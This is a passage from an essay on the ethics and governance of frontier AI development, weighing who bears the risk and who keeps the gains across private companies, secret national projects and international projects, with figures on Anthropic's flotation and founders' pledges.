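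Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The founders' pledged shares were then worth $112 billion. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued them at nearly $80 billion using the last private price. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI also filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June, without settling on a date.

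These gifts could be among the largest in history, but under the benefit-and-burden principle it matters who receives them. Anthropic recently committed $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. Food banks there will no doubt use the money well, but it won't help people elsewhere, such as a fisherman in Peru.

Neither company gives the people exposed to the risk a vote. The Truthdig essay quotes a 2016 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI has not done so.

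### The developers' defence

The developers have a serious reply, which begins with the point that if AI is coming anyway, only careless companies will build it unless careful ones take part. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if careless companies lead and 8 per cent if a careful company joins and sets better standards. By joining, the careful company would save an expected 160 million lives. The people exposed to the risk should then want it to join, whether or not it makes money.

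If those numbers are right, so is the conclusion. But the careful company may also make its rivals hurry, and if that raises the chance to 12 per cent, its entry adds an expected 160 million deaths. Häggström's account of the industry gives some reason to worry about this. Distrust of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped to create Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Each founder thought the world needed a more responsible developer, but the four companies now racing can't all be more careful than their rivals.

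A company that joins the AI race because its rivals are more reckless may be right about them, but the people put at risk would rather it stopped the race. If it cannot do that, it can still press for rules that bind every company, itself included. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. However, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to fall behind its rivals unless its AI systems help to build their successors. The defence that rivals are worse is most convincing from a company that would stop if others stopped and lets outsiders check that it has.

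The defence also has nothing to do with being a company. A government could use the same argument, and in 1942 one did.

Developers cite profit when they explain how they fund their work. Frontier research is extremely expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, which no charity could raise. A developer without revenue would have no frontier models to study and little influence over the companies that had them. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more its Foundation will have for philanthropy. Amodei said in a video for investors, described in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks while it delivers benefits and runs a viable business.

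This justifies earning money and paying investors enough to attract their capital, but not whatever the owners end up with. Anthropic's founders have weakened the case for large private fortunes by promising to give away 80 per cent of their shares while continuing to run the company, since that 80 per cent was apparently not what kept them at work. Revenue also pays for safety only if the company spends it on safety. By Mowshowitz's count Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford almost any safeguard that money buys. A year's delay would protect people more than many safeguards, but the need for revenue makes delay harder, and Anthropic may be unable to afford it.

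The developers can also say that most of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, presumably because its models were worth more than that to them, and its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent. Biologists everywhere can look up, for free, the protein shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If AI brings the "age of miracles" that Amodei told investors about, the fisherman in Peru may live longer because of it, which is a much better reason to offer him for the risk than an owner's dividend.

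Anthropic's shareholders must expect to keep far more in the future than an 11 per cent margin. At that quarter's rate, the company would make about $7.4 billion a year, a two-hundredth of its $1.5 trillion price. The benefits, however widely they spread, must also be weighed against the danger that the leaders describe. Shared equally, Anthropic's entire value would give each person on Earth about $188. At $10 for each one-in-a-million risk of death, that would compensate them for a 19-in-a-million risk. Even if Anthropic were responsible for only a hundredth of the 10 per cent danger in Amodei's lower estimate, its entire value would cover less than 2 per cent of the compensation.

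A developer that believes its leader's estimates of the risk cannot justify its work by the benefits it has delivered so far. It has to rely on extraordinary future benefits, or on the claim that the danger would be greater without it. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny has an easier case to make, if it can show that it is right.

### Five features, three kinds of project

A government could take over AI development in secret, or many governments could openly authorise a joint project. The table compares both with today's companies on the five possible meanings of "for profit".

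| Feature | Today's companies | A secret national project | An open international project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, rivalry, ideals | Security, rivalry, careers | Safety, shared benefits, prestige |
| Use of the people exposed | Trains on their writing, but they can sue | Could train on the same writing without their knowing | Could train on the same writing on published terms |
| Who keeps the gains | Owners and staff, while customers benefit too | One country, or just its government | Member countries, in agreed shares |
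| Public authority | General laws, and no vote on the danger | A few officials of one country | Many governments, though some do not represent their people |
| Incentive to run larger risks | Competition for customers and capital | Fear of rival states, with secrecy to hide mistakes | Weak if the main rivals join, strong if one stays out |

Private companies look worst in how the gains are shared, but only when compared with an international project. A secret national project might give foreigners nothing, while anyone with a phone can use a company's model. If the national project were military, foreigners might end up worse off, since the country that endangered them would also gain power over them.

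The secret project would have little claim to authority, because its officials, like the planners of the Trinity test, would answer to voters who did not know about their work. A company at least works in view of legislators, who can pass laws such as California's disclosure rules, and of employees, who can write open letters. But a legislature does not authorise something by failing to forbid it, and no legislature has voted to accept a particular chance of extinction.

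The international project does best in this comparison partly because it is untested. Volokh's warning against comparing an ideal with a stereotype applies here too. In practice, member states would quarrel over where to put the computers and who could inspect them, and any of them might run a secret project of its own.

### Proposals for a government project

Most American proposals for a state programme are more concerned with spies than with who profits. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that whoever controls an AI far more capable than people would have an unmatched strategic advantage, and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a new Manhattan Project. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation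 Warp Speed for AI* also says that Silicon Valley has no background in counterespionage. Its model is the 2020 programme in which the government paid companies to develop Covid vaccines quickly.

Other proposals are about power and profit. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if the companies fail in the financial markets. Anthropic's flotation three months later suggests that this may not happen soon. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and should not be left to oligarchs. AI Frontiers wants the government to step in once AI can do more of the research itself, so that the utilitarians it worries about no longer shape the result.

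Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. By June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), he was arguing that AI should spread widely instead of staying with a handful of companies or governments. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought the government should build AGI and then let everybody use it, but governments have not usually treated decisive weapons that way.

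Concentrated power is the most serious objection to a national project. A company that controlled a superhuman AI would still face police, courts and an army it did not command. A government would already command them, and with AI doing the work of soldiers and officials, it might no longer need many people's cooperation. Its citizens would then be much more exposed to unchecked power than any company's customers are today. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that people have called for central control of every major technology, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. This history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether AI is an exception. Opponents of state control also have to explain why the state, which controls nuclear weapons, should not control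 a technology whose makers say it might kill everyone.

A national project meant to win the AI race might also speed it up. Other governments can see what a company sells, but they would have to guess what a secret laboratory was making and would probably assume the worst. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Häggström argues that China's leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American leaders to destroy the world, in response to Americans who say they must hurry because of China.

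The race argument also helps private companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that comparisons with the Manhattan Project let companies claim lavish public support and make any limit on their power look unpatriotic. The owners might keep their profits while the public paid some of the costs. That would be a stronger ground for complaint than purely private or purely public development.

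### Contractors, licences and public shares

In practice, a programme would probably combine public and private parts. A government can direct a company without owning it, by buying its products, restricting its exports or inspecting its laboratories. It can also own the project and pay companies to do the work, as it did at Hanford, where Du Pont received its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

For the people exposed to the risk, the terms of payment would matter more than whether the contractor made a profit. Suppose a government pays a developer a fixed fee of $2 billion to build a powerful model, and releases the money only after independent inspectors approve it. The developer makes its profit and has no reason to rush the tests. If the government instead deducts $10 million for every day the model is late, a safety test that delays it by 30 days costs the developer $300 million. A ministry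 that promised its staff promotions for meeting the deadline would create much the same pressure without any private profit.

A government could also leave the companies private and give the public a share of them. A tenth of Anthropic would be worth about $150 billion, and the government could pass the dividends on to its citizens. That would spread the gains more widely, but only within one country, and it would give the regulator a reason to go easy on the company. If stopping a dangerous model cut the share price by a fifth, the government's stake would lose $30 billion in value. The government could avoid some of this conflict by taxing the company's profits instead, putting the money into a fund for people abroad, and using inspectors whose budget did not depend on the tax revenue. People abroad would then get some of the gains, but they would still have no say in whether to run the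 risk.
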